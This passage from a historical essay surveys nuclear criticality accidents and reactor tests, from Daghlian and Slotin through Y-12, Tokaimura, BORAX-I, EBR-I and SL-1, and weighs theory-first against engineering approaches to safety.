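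Schreiber doubted that automatic devices would have helped, because the number of neutrons rose too fast for any safety device he had seen at Los Alamos. He thought that remote control alone might have led to a real explosion, because someone or something still had to pull the assembly apart quickly, as Slotin did.

### A slip of the hand

Neither death resulted from an error in theory. Daghlian's counters correctly indicated the danger, and he acted on the reading. Slotin was holding the shell up because he knew what would happen if it came down. Malenfant says that both men were experienced, knew the danger and were doing work they had done before.

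Daghlian and Slotin each held the last piece above the assembly, which was dangerous because gravity would pull it toward higher k if his grip failed. Gravity helped lower k in the Chicago pile, where weights pulled the safety rods in, and in the Dragon, where the slug fell out of the stack by itself.

Neither man could correct his slip in time. When the Dragon was at its most reactive, the number of neutrons grew by a factor of e every 150 microseconds, and a person takes about a fifth of a second to react. In Daghlian's case, Frisch thought the first surge ended because the metal expanded as it heated. By moving quickly, the men could limit only the fissions that followed.

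Incomplete theory contributed to Daghlian's death in that he was stacking blocks to find a critical point the theorists could not calculate. It did not contribute to Slotin's death in this way, because his demonstration was not meant to measure anything new. Understanding the hazard did not protect either man, which counts against the view that knowing the physical law is enough for safety. But the understanding-first position, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, is that theory is necessary, and two careless procedures do not refute that.

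Hutchinson and colleagues object to judging these men by today's standards. In 1945 thousands of soldiers were dying every day, the experimenters were under immense time pressure, and nobody had done such work before. In a history that Schlesser included in *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Hugh Paxton, who later worked at the Pajarito site for decades, also attributes the hand work to "wartime urgency". Frisch remembered that chemists were waiting to take the Dragon's uranium back and turn it into metal for bombs.

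Wartime pressure explains a good deal about how the habits began, but less about the deaths. The Dragon group worked under the same pressure and finished within weeks, yet still built a wall and interlocks. Daghlian's accident came six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's came nine months after that. Malenfant blames the laboratory's management for not putting in effective safety controls after the earlier accidents. That seems fair in Slotin's case, because the ban on working alone did nothing to prevent a reflector from falling, and by May 1946 there had been time to do more.

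### The rules for remote experiments

After Slotin's accident, the laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until there was a place to do it by remote control. The new facility in Pajarito Canyon was ready in 1947. Hutchinson and colleagues list five of its requirements, given here with the accidents they bear on:

| Requirement | Bearing on the accidents of 1945 and 1946 |
|---|---|
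| Work remotely, unless the assembly could become critical only after several unlikely and independent failures at once (now called the double contingency principle) | One slip was enough to kill Daghlian, and one to kill Slotin |
| Monitor the neutrons, and assemble slowly enough for people to respond | A falling block or shell left no time to respond |
| Predict the critical point from measurements below it | Daghlian was already taking such measurements |
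| Have two independent safety devices that can each stop the reaction | The leaking box had none, and Slotin had wedges and his own hand |
| Follow written procedures | Slotin improvised his demonstration |

Schreiber had not expected new rules alone to prevent accidents. He wanted several people, each with a veto, to review every plan in advance, and an observer whose only job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also recommended moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous.

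Accidents continued, but with the operators at a distance. In his foreword to McLaughlin and colleagues' review, Paxton recalls that the person at the controls cried out "a disaster!" at the first unplanned burst. The operators were a quarter of a mile away, and neither that burst nor the later ones hurt any of them.

Some of these bursts were larger than the fatal ones. On 1 February 1951 a crew finished a measurement on two pieces of uranium under water and triggered the scram. The fast safety device lifted one piece, and the moving water pushed the two closer together. This caused about 10¹⁷ fissions, ten times as many as in Daghlian's accident, but nobody received a dose and the crew was using the area again two days later. In December 1962 another crew wrongly assumed that somebody had run and checked an assembly the day before. It went past prompt critical while a machine was still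 raising it, but again nobody received a measurable dose.

The quarter mile is good evidence for the engineering position, because it protected people from causes nobody had foreseen, including a fault in a safety device. But a quarter mile is safe only if the burst cannot be too large, so choosing it required some idea of the worst case. In *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility*, Geer, Koontz and colleagues judged that distance and, in some cases, shielding would protect people from an extreme accident of 10¹⁹ fissions, a thousand times as many as in Daghlian's accident. By then physicists had good reason to believe that such bursts are limited, because they had studied deliberate bursts in metal assemblies and understood how heating and expansion end them.

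### Hand assembly in the Soviet Union and Russia

Even with remote control, somebody still has to put the pieces in place by hand before a machine can bring them together. The worst later accidents with metal assemblies happened at that stage, in the Soviet Union and Russia.

On the evening of 5 April 1968, at the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, two specialists set out to repeat an assembly from earlier that day with one change. The senior specialist wrongly expected the change to have little effect on reactivity. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the pair had also left part of the assembly in an unsafe position and had not switched their warning instrument back on. Nobody was in the control room. The laboratory's rules required them to assume that every unmeasured system was critical, a precaution that would have allowed for the mistake about the physics. They were in a hurry and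 had theater tickets for that evening. Both died, one after three days and the other after 54 days.

The accident at Sarov, another Russian weapons laboratory, came almost thirty years later. On 17 June 1997 an expert was rebuilding an assembly that had worked safely in 1972. He took its dimensions from the original logbook but copied one wrongly, so the version he built was more reactive than he thought. He broke the rules by working alone and without completing the paperwork. As he positioned an upper piece of the reflector, it dropped onto the assembly.

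He saw a flash, left the room, shut the door and reported the accident. He had received about 4,850 rad and died less than three days later. He had relied on a wrong number and his own grip, although physicists understood such assemblies far better than they had in 1945.

The automatic scram worked as designed and lowered the table under the assembly, but this did not stop the reaction because the pieces that needed to separate stayed together. After the first burst, the reaction settled at a steady power of about 480 watts and continued for six and a half days, until a remotely operated vacuum gripper lifted most of the assembly away. By then there had been about 10¹⁹ fissions, as many as in the extreme accident that Geer and colleagues had considered for Los Alamos. The people in the control room, behind about three meters of concrete, received no significant dose.

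## Accidents in fuel-processing plants and the double contingency principle

The experimenters at Los Alamos and Sarov knew what a chain reaction was and approached one on purpose. Work in the plants that purified uranium and plutonium was never supposed to come close to a chain reaction. Workers there stood within arm's reach of the material, often without shielding, and many had never heard that a chain reaction was possible.

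### Feynman at Oak Ridge

During the war, a plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235 for the bomb. Most of its staff did not know what they were making, and the Army wanted to keep it that way. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that Emilio Segrè went to Oak Ridge to sort out faulty measurements and saw workers wheeling along a tank of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way, and they said they would. The Army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needs and knew the plant would never hold that much purified material. But it did not know that water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start in a solution with far less uranium.

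Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had one group calculate safe limits for solutions and another for dry powder, and sent Feynman to deliver them. Feynman found that there were boxes on both sides of a wall, a danger Segrè had missed. The remedies were to add cadmium to the solutions and put more space between the boxes.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the rules without the reasons. Feynman answered that people could not obey the rules unless they understood how they worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the reasons. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and gave in. The staff then formed groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the new plant so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous accumulation. When they showed Feynman the drawings, he pointed at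 a symbol he did not recognize and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, hoping to learn whether it was a valve at all. The engineers traced the pipes and discovered that he had found a flaw by chance.

Feynman told these stories from memory and to amuse, and he exaggerated when he said the plant would have blown up. A chain reaction in a solution can kill people beside it but rarely damages even the vessel. His general account is still credible. In the history that Schlesser reprinted, Hugh Paxton writes that designers of the wartime plants had no guidance on criticality, because experiments had to wait for the first enriched uranium and plutonium.

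### Twenty-two accidents

Workers in a processing plant cannot find the critical point the way Fermi did. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956) explains that without a strong neutron source and carefully placed detectors, the neutron count usually stays too low to be useful until the material is already past critical. Equipping a whole plant with these was impractical, so plants had to rely on people keeping to limits set in advance.

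McLaughlin and colleagues describe every known case from 1953 to 1999 in which this failed and a chain reaction started. Their list gives these totals:

| Period | United States | Soviet Union and Russia | Britain and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1952 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–1956 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1957–1965 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 1966–1999 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Fuel-processing plants had no criticality accidents in their first decade, probably more because they were small and handled little material than because of good practice. Production then grew much faster than attention to criticality, and around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one accident a year. The rate later fell to about one every ten years.

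Nine people died in the 22 accidents, and three survivors lost limbs. All but one of the accidents happened in solutions or slurries, which leak, flow and collect in unexpected places. None happened in storage or transport.

McLaughlin and colleagues found no new physics in any of the accidents and attributed none to a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist. Equipment failure played a minor part or none. Every accident had several causes, of which human action was the dominant one. Supervisors, managers and regulators shared responsibility each time. Two accidents followed from laboratory results miscommunicated by telephone. In another, a worker died because a supervisor improvised to bring a process back within its limits before management noticed. One American plant had an accident 131 days after it opened, before any regulator had visited.

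The finding about calculations is weaker than it sounds. The Soviet plant at Mayak had the first accident and six later ones. In 1953, a staff physicist there handled criticality safety part-time, and the operators had no training in it. They were using vessels that the rules required them to keep empty and ignoring each vessel's plutonium limit. An accident cannot be blamed on a calculation whose result people disregarded. Wide margins can also hide a calculation error by making it harmless.

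Equipment also contributed to some accidents. At Novosibirsk in 1997, two tanks had bulged over the years while uranium built up inside them, and together these changes caused a chain reaction. People had also failed to inspect the tanks, but nearly every equipment failure could be called a human failure on those grounds.

### Y-12, 1958

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge recovered enriched uranium from scrap. In June 1958 it was moving this work from an old wing to a new one, and a pipe temporarily connected the two. A single closed valve in the pipe separated concentrated uranium solution in the new wing from a set of tanks in the old one.

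The tanks were too narrow for a chain reaction. Workers had taken them apart for the monthly inventory, cleaned them, and put them back together. They now had to fill the tanks with water to check for leaks, then drain it into a steel drum wide enough for a chain reaction if the wrong liquid went into it.

*Accidental Radiation Excursion at the Y-12 Plant* (1958), a report by the plant's operator, Union Carbide Nuclear Company, reconstructs what happened on 16 June. The valve between the wings had been leaking since the night before. At five in the morning a foreman noticed liquid in a glass pipe, found that a second valve was letting it through, and tightened that valve. This made the solution back up into one of the clean tanks. The shift changed at seven. Accounts conflict on whether the foreman mentioned the leak, and nobody wrote it in the log.

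The foreman who took over the leak test knew that workers had cleaned the tanks, so he did not look at the level gauges. He did have an operator check the valve between the wings. The operator tightened it at half past one, too late to prevent the accident. Shortly before two, the operator opened the drain, and the uranium solution ran into the drum ahead of the water.

Another operator was standing by the drum to watch for anything unusual. He had six years' experience and knew that the solution was a distinctive yellow, but it flowed for about 15 minutes before he saw fumes and then a blue flash. Nobody has explained why he did not notice it sooner.

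The reaction pulsed because fission splits some of the water into gas, and the bubbles expand the liquid and lower k. When they escape, k rises again. The pulses continued for about 20 minutes, until water flowing into the drum had diluted the solution enough to stop the reaction. Eight men received estimated doses of 29 to 461 rem. None died in the weeks that followed, which the investigators credit to the quick evacuation, although two of the men left by a route that took them closer to the drum.

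In Y-12's *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident*, Bill Clark, the last survivor, says he mistook flashes on the ceiling for welding. He learned of his exposure hours later, while in line to have his badge checked. The original estimate of his dose was 29 rem, the lowest of the eight, but he now accepts a 2002 estimate of 165 rem, so the original figures may be unreliable.

The organization knew about this hazard. One of its rules forbade moving process liquids from a safe-shaped container to an unsafe one. Another required cadmium in any unsafe container used to collect dilute liquids, such as mop water. The staff thought neither rule applied to clean tanks full of water. Two years earlier, Callihan and colleagues had warned in a guide that somebody might put a large bucket under a leaking safe-shaped column, and two Y-12 staff members had reviewed drafts of the guide. The chemical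 operators and foremen involved had all attended training in February and March 1958 that described an accident much like the one in June.

Ignorance of physics therefore explains little here. Nobody knew the full state of the plant that day. One foreman knew about a leak but thought the leak test was over, and the next foreman knew about the test but not the leak.

### Tokaimura, 1999

At Tokaimura in Japan, the workers knew much less. Three operators at the fuel company JCO were preparing uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The uranium was more enriched than the plant's usual product, so it could go critical more easily. The company's license required them to dissolve it in small batches in one vessel and mix the batches in tall, narrow columns where no chain reaction was possible.

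McLaughlin and colleagues describe two departures from the license. The company's own procedure replaced the first vessel with steel buckets, which saved about an hour. In the second, far more serious departure, the operators poured the solution into a wide tank instead of the columns, apparently because the tank had a stirrer and the columns drained through a tap awkwardly close to the floor. They still dissolved one batch at a time, as the limit required, but combined the batches in the tank, where the limit no longer protected them. On 30 September, near the end of the seventh batch, the radiation alarms went off.

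The operator who was pouring died after 210 days, and the one holding the funnel died after 82. The third, at a desk a few meters away, survived. The reaction continued for nearly 20 hours because water in a cooling jacket around the tank reflected neutrons back into the solution. Teams of workers outside the building took turns opening the pipes to drain the jacket, then forced out the last of the water with gas. About 200 nearby residents had to leave their homes. Most received less than 0.5 rem, and none received more than 2.5.

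Whoever designed the licensed process understood why the columns were narrow. By 1999, people at every level of the company understood this poorly. The license stated that a criticality accident was not credible, and the government's reviewers had accepted that statement. JCO therefore had no plan for such an accident and had to bring in neutron detectors and experts from neighboring laboratories. As Feynman had predicted, the operators broke a rule whose purpose they did not know.

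### Two unlikely changes

Callihan and colleagues preferred to make a process safe by the shape of its equipment. Where that was impossible, they accepted a design only if a chain reaction would require at least two simultaneous and independent events. This rule became the double contingency principle, which now requires that a criticality accident be impossible without at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in the process.

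Suppose workers store uranium in containers, one batch in each, a fixed distance apart. Engineers choose a batch small enough that a container mistakenly loaded with two batches stays below critical, as do two ordinary containers that touch. An accident then requires both a double batch and a misplaced container. If each happens once in 1,000 operations, for unrelated reasons, they coincide once in a million. But suppose every double batch results from a misread label, and half the time the same misreading also leads the worker to misplace the container. The two then coincide once in 2,000 operations, so nearly all of the protection depends on the mistakes being independent.

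The accident at Y-12 required more than two failures, but they were not independent, and not all of them were unlikely. The temporary connection between the wings had split responsibility among several foremen, which contributed to the poor communication. Draining tanks into a drum without cadmium was normal practice. At Tokaimura, a single decision to use the wide tank defeated both the safe shape and the batch limit.

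Some uranium enrichment plants have also counted an event as one of the two contingencies without having any specific control to make it unlikely, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NMSS-0021*. One such event was the failure of a bank of evaporators that had failed before. The commission considered the issue isolated and of low safety significance. It also expected that new rules requiring a systematic analysis of the controls a plant relies on would help prevent such mistakes. *Discussion Of Contingencies*, a guide for reviewers of such analyses, requires a plant to treat an event as part of normal operation unless it can show that the event is unlikely and independent.

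### Vessels that cannot go critical

A safe shape removes much of this guesswork. Neutrons escape through the surface of a liquid, and a long thin pipe or a shallow pan has a lot of surface for its volume. If the pipe is narrow enough, so many neutrons escape that k stays below 1 no matter how much solution it holds. Workers can overfill it or misread a label without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

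Such equipment is expensive and slows production, so plants were often late to install it. The safety committee at Los Alamos reviewed the laboratory's plutonium plant about a month before an accident there in December 1958. The laboratory already planned to replace the plant's large tanks with narrow pipes, and the committee thought the operating rules, which had worked for more than seven years, would be enough for the six to eight months until the pipes arrived. In the accident, an operator started the stirrer in one of the large tanks and died 36 hours later.

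Safe shapes have limits too. Several safe vessels close together can become critical, because neutrons that escape from one enter the next. The liquid can also get out. In Idaho in 1959, an operator forced air into a bank of narrow tanks to mix the solution. This started a siphon that carried the solution into a large waste tank, over a high loop of pipe that the designers had added to prevent such a transfer.

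### Checking a calculation against an experiment

In 1956, according to Callihan and colleagues, theory could not predict critical amounts to better than about 15 or 20%. They based their limits on experiments, extrapolated to fill the gaps, and added a margin. Their mass limits left room for uncertain data and for a worker loading twice the permitted amount. Designers also sized most pipes as if deep water surrounded them, mainly because nobody knew how well the nearby walls, equipment and people would reflect neutrons.

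Computers later made calculation much more useful, provided that analysts first validated their programs against real assemblies. To validate a program, they use it to calculate k for an experiment that was exactly critical, where the right answer is 1. Paxton gives the example of one of the first Oak Ridge experiments, for which a later program gave 0.999. The error is tiny but on the unsafe side, because it makes a critical assembly look slightly subcritical.

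A single good result from a program is not enough to show that a vessel is safe. Suppose the program calculates values of k between 0.990 and 1.004 for a range of critical experiments. A vessel with a calculated k of 0.990 might then be critical. An analyst would have to subtract a further margin from that figure, say 0.05, for whatever the experiments did not cover, which gives a limit of 0.94. Even this limit is sound only if the experiments resemble the plant in fuel, moderator and shape.

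### Why accidents became rarer

McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the drop in accidents after the mid-1960s to safer vessels, specialist staff, closer attention from management, and published data and standards. These came in together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Nearly all Soviet process vessels had unsafe shapes before 1953, and by 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them.

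Physicists could explain all 22 accidents, but people still died in them, including specialists. In January 1958 a trained team at Mayak was measuring critical conditions in a tank of uranium solution. After each experiment, they were supposed to drain the tank bit by bit into small bottles. They judged that what remained was far below critical, so they unbolted the tank and lifted it to pour out the rest. The liquid changed shape, their bodies reflected neutrons into it, and it went past prompt critical. Three of them died within a week. Together with the training at Y-12, this is evidence against Feynman's hope that explaining the physics would be enough, although Tokaimura supports his warning about leaving it unexplained.

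But the most effective remedy came directly from physics. A narrow pipe protects a worker who knows nothing about neutrons, and its designer can guarantee this only because physicists know how shape affects the escape of neutrons and have measured the result. This gives the understanding-first position a good but limited case, because a theory with errors of 15 or 20% was good enough once experiments and safety margins made up for them.

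*Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the Education Committee of the American Nuclear Society's Nuclear Criticality Safety Division (NCSD), still lists the 1999 Tokaimura accident as the most recent worldwide and dates the last one in the United States to 1978. Six accidents occurred in the 34 years from 1966 to 1999. At that rate, the chance of none in the next 21 years would have been only 2 or 3%. The risk has therefore probably fallen further, though some of the decline may be because plants process less material than they did during the Cold War.

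Hackaday's *It's Critical Don't Pile Up Your Fissionable Material* (2024) recounts a near miss at Los Alamos in 2011. Technicians celebrated making several plutonium rods by arranging them on a table for a photograph. A supervisor came back, saw how close together the rods were, and told the technicians to separate them.

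## Idaho test reactors: BORAX-I, EBR-I and SL-1

Unlike a processing plant, where a chain reaction is unwanted, a reactor has to sustain one, so its designers must also know what happens if it runs away. In the early 1950s they could only estimate this. They could test it at the National Reactor Testing Station, a large tract of Idaho desert owned by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* (2024) names a series of test reactors there that established safe operating limits for different designs.

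### Steam as a brake

Walter Zinn's group at Argonne National Laboratory built BORAX-I in 1953 to find out how a water-moderated reactor behaves when its water boils. The group expected boiling to stop a power surge, because steam that displaces water in such a core lowers k. They calculated that k would fall by 0.27% for each 1% of the core's water that turned to steam, so steam in 15% of the water would cancel an excess of about 4% in k. But the calculation did not show whether the steam would form in time.

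BORAX-I was an open tank, four feet wide and partly buried, with a core of thin uranium-aluminum plates. It had five control rods. Springs could shoot the central one down and out of the core in under a quarter of a second, which raised k. Dietrich describes the procedure in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*. From half a mile away, the operators brought the reactor to critical at about one watt, ejected the central rod, and left the reactor alone until a timer dropped the other rods in.

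The group repeated this many times in 1953, adding a little more reactivity each time, but only as much as the previous runs suggested was safe. In the fastest run, the reactor period (the time power takes to grow by a factor of e) was 5 milliseconds. Steam stopped the rise in power, but it also threw water thirty feet into the air and bent the fuel plates.

Most of these runs began with water at the boiling point. In 1954 the group used cold water, which is a harder test because the plates have to get hotter before they make enough steam. At periods from about 130 down to 14 milliseconds, the reactor still stopped its own power surge. More steam usually formed than was needed to stop the surge, so power dropped steeply, rose again, and settled between 1 and 10 megawatts without anyone touching the controls.

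### The destruction of BORAX-I

The group was planning a larger reactor and had no further use for BORAX-I, so they proposed a last run violent enough to start melting the fuel. The AEC and its safety advisers agreed. The group based their forecast of the run on the few cold-water runs of 1953. On the morning of 22 July 1954, the operators ejected a stronger central rod, worth about 4% in reactivity.

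| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor period | 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Energy released | 80 megajoules | 135 megajoules |
| Fuel melted | about 4% of the plates | most of the core |

The physicists had predicted the behavior of the neutrons well. They had calculated that steam would begin to act when the rod had added about 80% of its reactivity, and the measured period implies 82%, or an excess of 3.26%. A prompt neutron in BORAX-I lived for about 65 microseconds. Beyond prompt critical, the period is roughly that lifetime divided by the excess over the delayed share:

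0.000065 / (0.0326 − 0.0065) = 0.0025 seconds

The energy released was about 70% higher than the forecast of 80 megajoules, even though power rose slightly more slowly than expected. The figure of 135 megajoules comes from a cobalt foil that the group recovered from the debris. A chemical analysis of fission products gave 109 megajoules, which is still well above the forecast.

Heat and steam were harder to predict than neutrons. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), on a later accident at the site, estimates that in a fast surge steam forms about 3 milliseconds after a plate's surface reaches boiling temperature. During that delay, power grows by about a third if the period is 10 milliseconds, and more than triples if it is 2.6 milliseconds. In a faster surge, heat also has less time to reach the surface of the plates, where the steam forms. The center of a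 plate was only a few percent hotter than its surface in the milder runs, but Dietrich reports a calculated difference of more than a factor of two for the last run.

The melting forecast was much further off than the energy forecast because melting has a threshold. The group had aimed to bring only the hottest spots to the melting point. With 70% more energy than forecast, much of the rest of the core also passed that point.

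Dietrich blamed the uncertainties of extrapolation. Extending the curve from the milder 1954 runs to 2.6 milliseconds would have given a better estimate. It predicts a peak of 14,000 megawatts, and the measured peak was between 13,000 and 20,000. But the group had no earlier data from which to extrapolate the explosion. A damaged pressure gauge indicated at least 6,000 pounds per square inch, and probably more than 10,000, in a tank designed for 125. The blast threw the one-ton control rod mechanism about thirty feet into the air.

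Dietrich could not establish whether steam alone had caused the explosion or whether molten aluminum had also reacted with the water. A later test series, SPERT, approached the same conditions more gradually. McLaughlin and colleagues report that two runs with periods of about 5 milliseconds melted a little fuel and gave no sign that further extrapolation was unsafe. In the next run, in November 1962, the period was 3.2 milliseconds. The nuclear burst closely matched the prediction, but about 15 milliseconds later a steam explosion wrecked the core.

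Small steps had worked for Fermi in Chicago because he knew from theory which quantity would approach zero as the pile neared critical. The SPERT group had no such warning sign for a steam explosion. Accurate measurements at every step could still fail to show that the next step would be different in kind. Supporters of the understanding-first position can fairly cite this as a limit of testing. The engineering side can answer that the group had chosen a site where they lost only a reactor when they were wrong.

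### EBR-I and the experiment that melted its core

Experimental Breeder Reactor I (EBR-I) stood about half a mile from BORAX-I. It had no moderator and ran on fast neutrons. A liquid alloy of sodium and potassium cooled its core, which was about the size of a football. Argonne had built it to show that a reactor could make new fuel at least as fast as it used up the old.

When the operators ran EBR-I with too little coolant for its power, they found that a rise in power at first increased reactivity and only later reduced it. This behavior was unintended, and nobody could explain it. Positive feedback is dangerous in any reactor, and it later contributed to the destruction of a full-sized one at Chernobyl. The physicists wanted to measure EBR-I's positive feedback against the temperature of the fuel.

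On 29 November 1955 the operators started EBR-I at about 11 watts with the coolant pumps off. To let the power rise, they disconnected the automatic trip for short reactor periods (rapid rises in power) and set the high-power trips well above the normal level. According to Idaho National Laboratory, they planned to shut down at 1,500 kilowatts or when the power was doubling every second.

For five minutes the power grew slowly and steadily, then it began to grow faster. After a little over eight minutes, power doubled from about 480 to 1,000 kilowatts in one second, and the operator called for a shutdown. An assistant misunderstood him and used a slow-moving control rod instead of the fast shutdown. Power dipped from 1,750 kilowatts to 1,250, but returned to 1,750 within about 0.6 seconds. The operator then pressed the correct button himself, which dropped the heavy uranium cup surrounding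 the core so that more neutrons escaped.

The delay was only about a second, but in that time the power probably reached some 9,000 kilowatts. Nearly two-thirds of the total energy came after the first attempt to stop the run. The middle of the core melted. Slightly radioactive gas leaked into the building and everyone left, but nobody received a significant dose.

The AEC later listed the cause as an incorrect scram, in *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971). That is true, but the plan was also at fault. The physicists had turned off an automatic protection to study an effect they did not understand, and had left themselves about a second to correct a mistake. They also did not get the measurement, because the temperature sensors in the fuel failed or gave misleading readings, and the power trace ran off the top of the chart for the two seconds that mattered most.

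### How the rods bent

The wrecked core provided some of the information that the instruments had not recorded. Workers built a temporary shielded enclosure on top of the reactor to remove the core, as *The EBR-I Meltdown* describes, and then sent the core away for dissection.

One question was whether melting fuel had spread out and ended the reaction, which would mean that reactors of this kind could shut themselves down. Physicists calculated that if this had happened, the run would have released at least 25 megajoules and the center of the core would have passed 2,000°C. The damage they found was too mild for that and fitted a release of about 14 megajoules, which meant that the falling cup had ended the reaction. Without the dissection, they might have gone on believing that the melting fuel had done so.

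*A Mechanism Explaining The Instability Of EBR-I, Mark III* (1961) attributes the positive feedback to the bowing of the fuel rods. Each rod was hotter on the side facing the middle of the core, where the power was highest. That side expanded more, so the rod curved inward. With the rods closer together, fewer neutrons escaped and k rose. This happened almost at once, because the fuel heats first.

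The negative feedback came from a metal plate that expanded as it warmed (accounts differ on which plate). Touran (2022) explains that the plate bent and spread the rods apart. The coolant carried heat to the plate, so with the pumps off the plate responded too late to oppose the bowing.

Argonne could test this explanation. If bowing caused the effect, rods that could not bow should not produce it. In 1957 EBR-I received a new core with zirconium spacers and other parts to hold the fuel rigid. The operators moved a small neutron absorber rhythmically in and out of the core and measured how the power responded. The stiffened core was stable, and the physicists concluded that the old one had been unstable chiefly because nothing held its rods firmly against one another.

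The last second of the accident, which the instruments failed to record, is less certain. Twenty years later, Lellouche (1975) reanalyzed the accident in *The EBR-I Incident* and got far better agreement with the data by assuming that the coolant also had positive feedback late in the surge. This does not conflict with the tests on the new core, which concerned the instability the operators had seen before the accident.

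Designers could have used existing engineering theory to predict that a rod heated on one side will bend. They learned from the experiment that this small mechanical effect significantly affected the neutrons' behavior, and that they had left it out of their analysis.

### One rod at SL-1

SL-1 was a small boiling-water reactor that Argonne designed for remote Army bases. Servicemen operated it under a contractor, Combustion Engineering. The Army wanted it to run for three years without new fuel, so the designers gave it much more uranium than it needed at first and offset the extra reactivity with five control rods and strips containing boron. The central rod was by far the most effective.

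With every rod in, k was about 3% below 1. Raising the central rod alone could more than make up the difference, and the operators knew this, because in September 1960 they had made the reactor critical that way. Two months later they added strips of cadmium to absorb more neutrons, but did not measure the central rod again. General Electric, which investigated the accident, estimated the new critical height from the older measurements:

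| Height of the central rod above its lowest position | Inches |
|---|---|
| Where a clamp held it during maintenance | about 3 |
| Critical, as measured in September 1960 | 14.3 |
| Critical on the night of the accident (estimate) | 16.7 |
| Prompt critical (estimate) | 17.6 |
| Where investigators found it | 20 |

Less than an inch of rod travel separated critical from prompt critical. In normal operation a motor drove the rod and all five rods rose together, so the reactor did not come near prompt critical. But maintenance crews had to disconnect the rods from their drives. To reconnect a rod, someone stood on top of the reactor and lifted it a short way by hand.

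On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting SL-1's control rods to their drives after a holiday shutdown. One of them raised the central rod about 20 inches, which put reactivity about 2.4% above critical. Power rose with a period of about 4 milliseconds to about 19,000 megawatts in a reactor rated at 3 megawatts. The metal at the center of the hottest fuel plates began to vaporize.

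Steam ended the burst, as it had in BORAX-I, and the energy was nearly the same, about 130 megajoules. But SL-1 had a heavy lid bolted over a partly filled vessel. The steam drove the seven feet of water above the core upward at about 160 feet per second. When the water struck the lid, the pressure reached about 10,000 pounds per square inch, which shot heavy plugs out of the lid and lifted the vessel nine feet. Two of the men died at once and the third about two hours later.

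General Electric called this water hammer the most unexpected finding of the investigation. The motion that did all the visible damage used less than 1% of the energy released, and the worst of the damage would not have happened in an open tank. Because BORAX-I was an open tank, its test showed what a burst of this size does to the fuel but could not show the added effect of a lid.

### Why the man pulled the rod

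Nobody knows why the SL-1 control rod rose so far. The investigators ruled out a chemical explosive and a hydrogen explosion, which left manual withdrawal. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, they built a mock-up with a rod of the right weight and had men of different strengths lift it. Pulling as hard as they could, the men raised the rod from the critical height to 20 inches in about 50 milliseconds. A casual pull took 75 milliseconds. Steam would have needed about 100 milliseconds to form, so either pull would have raised the rod to 20 inches before it did.

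McLaughlin and colleagues write that the operator pulled the rod out as rapidly as he could. General Electric's tests make that unlikely, because if he had kept pulling at full strength, the rod would have moved well past 20 inches before the burst jammed it in place. The evidence is consistent with either a short jerk or a stuck rod that suddenly came free, and General Electric could not tell which happened. Idaho National Laboratory notes that this rod had a history of sticking.

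### The stuck-rod rule

According to Idaho National Laboratory, AEC commissioner Robert Wilson told a congressional committee in June 1961 that future designs would not allow a reactor to go critical through the movement of a single rod. This remedy did not depend on knowing why the SL-1 rod had been withdrawn. Engineers generally state the rule as a requirement that a reactor stay shut down with its most effective rod fully withdrawn and all the others in.

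No single rod may be worth more than the margin by which the full set of rods holds the reactor below critical. SL-1 had a margin of 3%, but the first 20 inches of its central rod were worth about 5.4%. A designer can meet the rule by using more and weaker rods, or by loading less excess fuel. The rule covers a rod that someone pulls out carelessly or deliberately, a rod that jumps free and a broken drive. It also covers a rod that jams outside the core during a scram, when the other rods have to shut the reactor down without it.

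This reasoning is the same as in the double contingency principle and has the same weakness, since a crew that wrongly lifts one rod might lift a second for the same reason. Designers therefore also fitted drives that limit how fast a rod can move, according to What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster*. At the Idaho site, two-page procedures grew into thick books.

Like the spare tubes at Hanford, the rule supports the engineering position. But applying it requires knowing each rod's worth and determining it again when the core changes, which nobody at SL-1 had done since November.

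### What the desert made possible

One argument for destroying BORAX-I was that the hazards of reactor accidents would remain speculative until scientists measured them. The tests replaced some of that speculation with measurements of how strong and fast the steam feedback was. EBR-I revealed an effect missing from the calculations, the bending of its rods. A better theory might have predicted both results, but in 1955 nobody had a reason to look for bending rods until the reactor behaved unexpectedly.

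The cores of these reactors were small enough that losing one was acceptable. A power plant producing 3,000 megawatts of heat releases the 135 megajoules that destroyed BORAX-I in about a twentieth of a second. Such a plant also holds far more fission products, because it has run for months or years and BORAX-I had run only briefly. Engineers could not responsibly destroy a large plant to learn how it would behave, which is one reason they later disagreed about how far they could trust small tests of emergency cooling.

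Distance provided the rest of the protection, with some help from the weather. The BORAX-I group postponed their last run by a day because the wind was unfavorable. On the 22nd it blew toward empty desert, but it reversed about two hours after the explosion. That afternoon, radiation at the station's central buildings rose to about five times its normal level, then returned to normal the next day. A forecast that held for only two hours would have been a poor safeguard with a larger core.

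The damage also stayed where people could study it. At SL-1 the work was slow because radiation limited each person to minutes inside the building, and General Electric used about 475 people over fourteen months. They recovered wires that the operators had put into the core shortly before the accident to measure neutrons, and used them to work out how much energy each part of the core had released.

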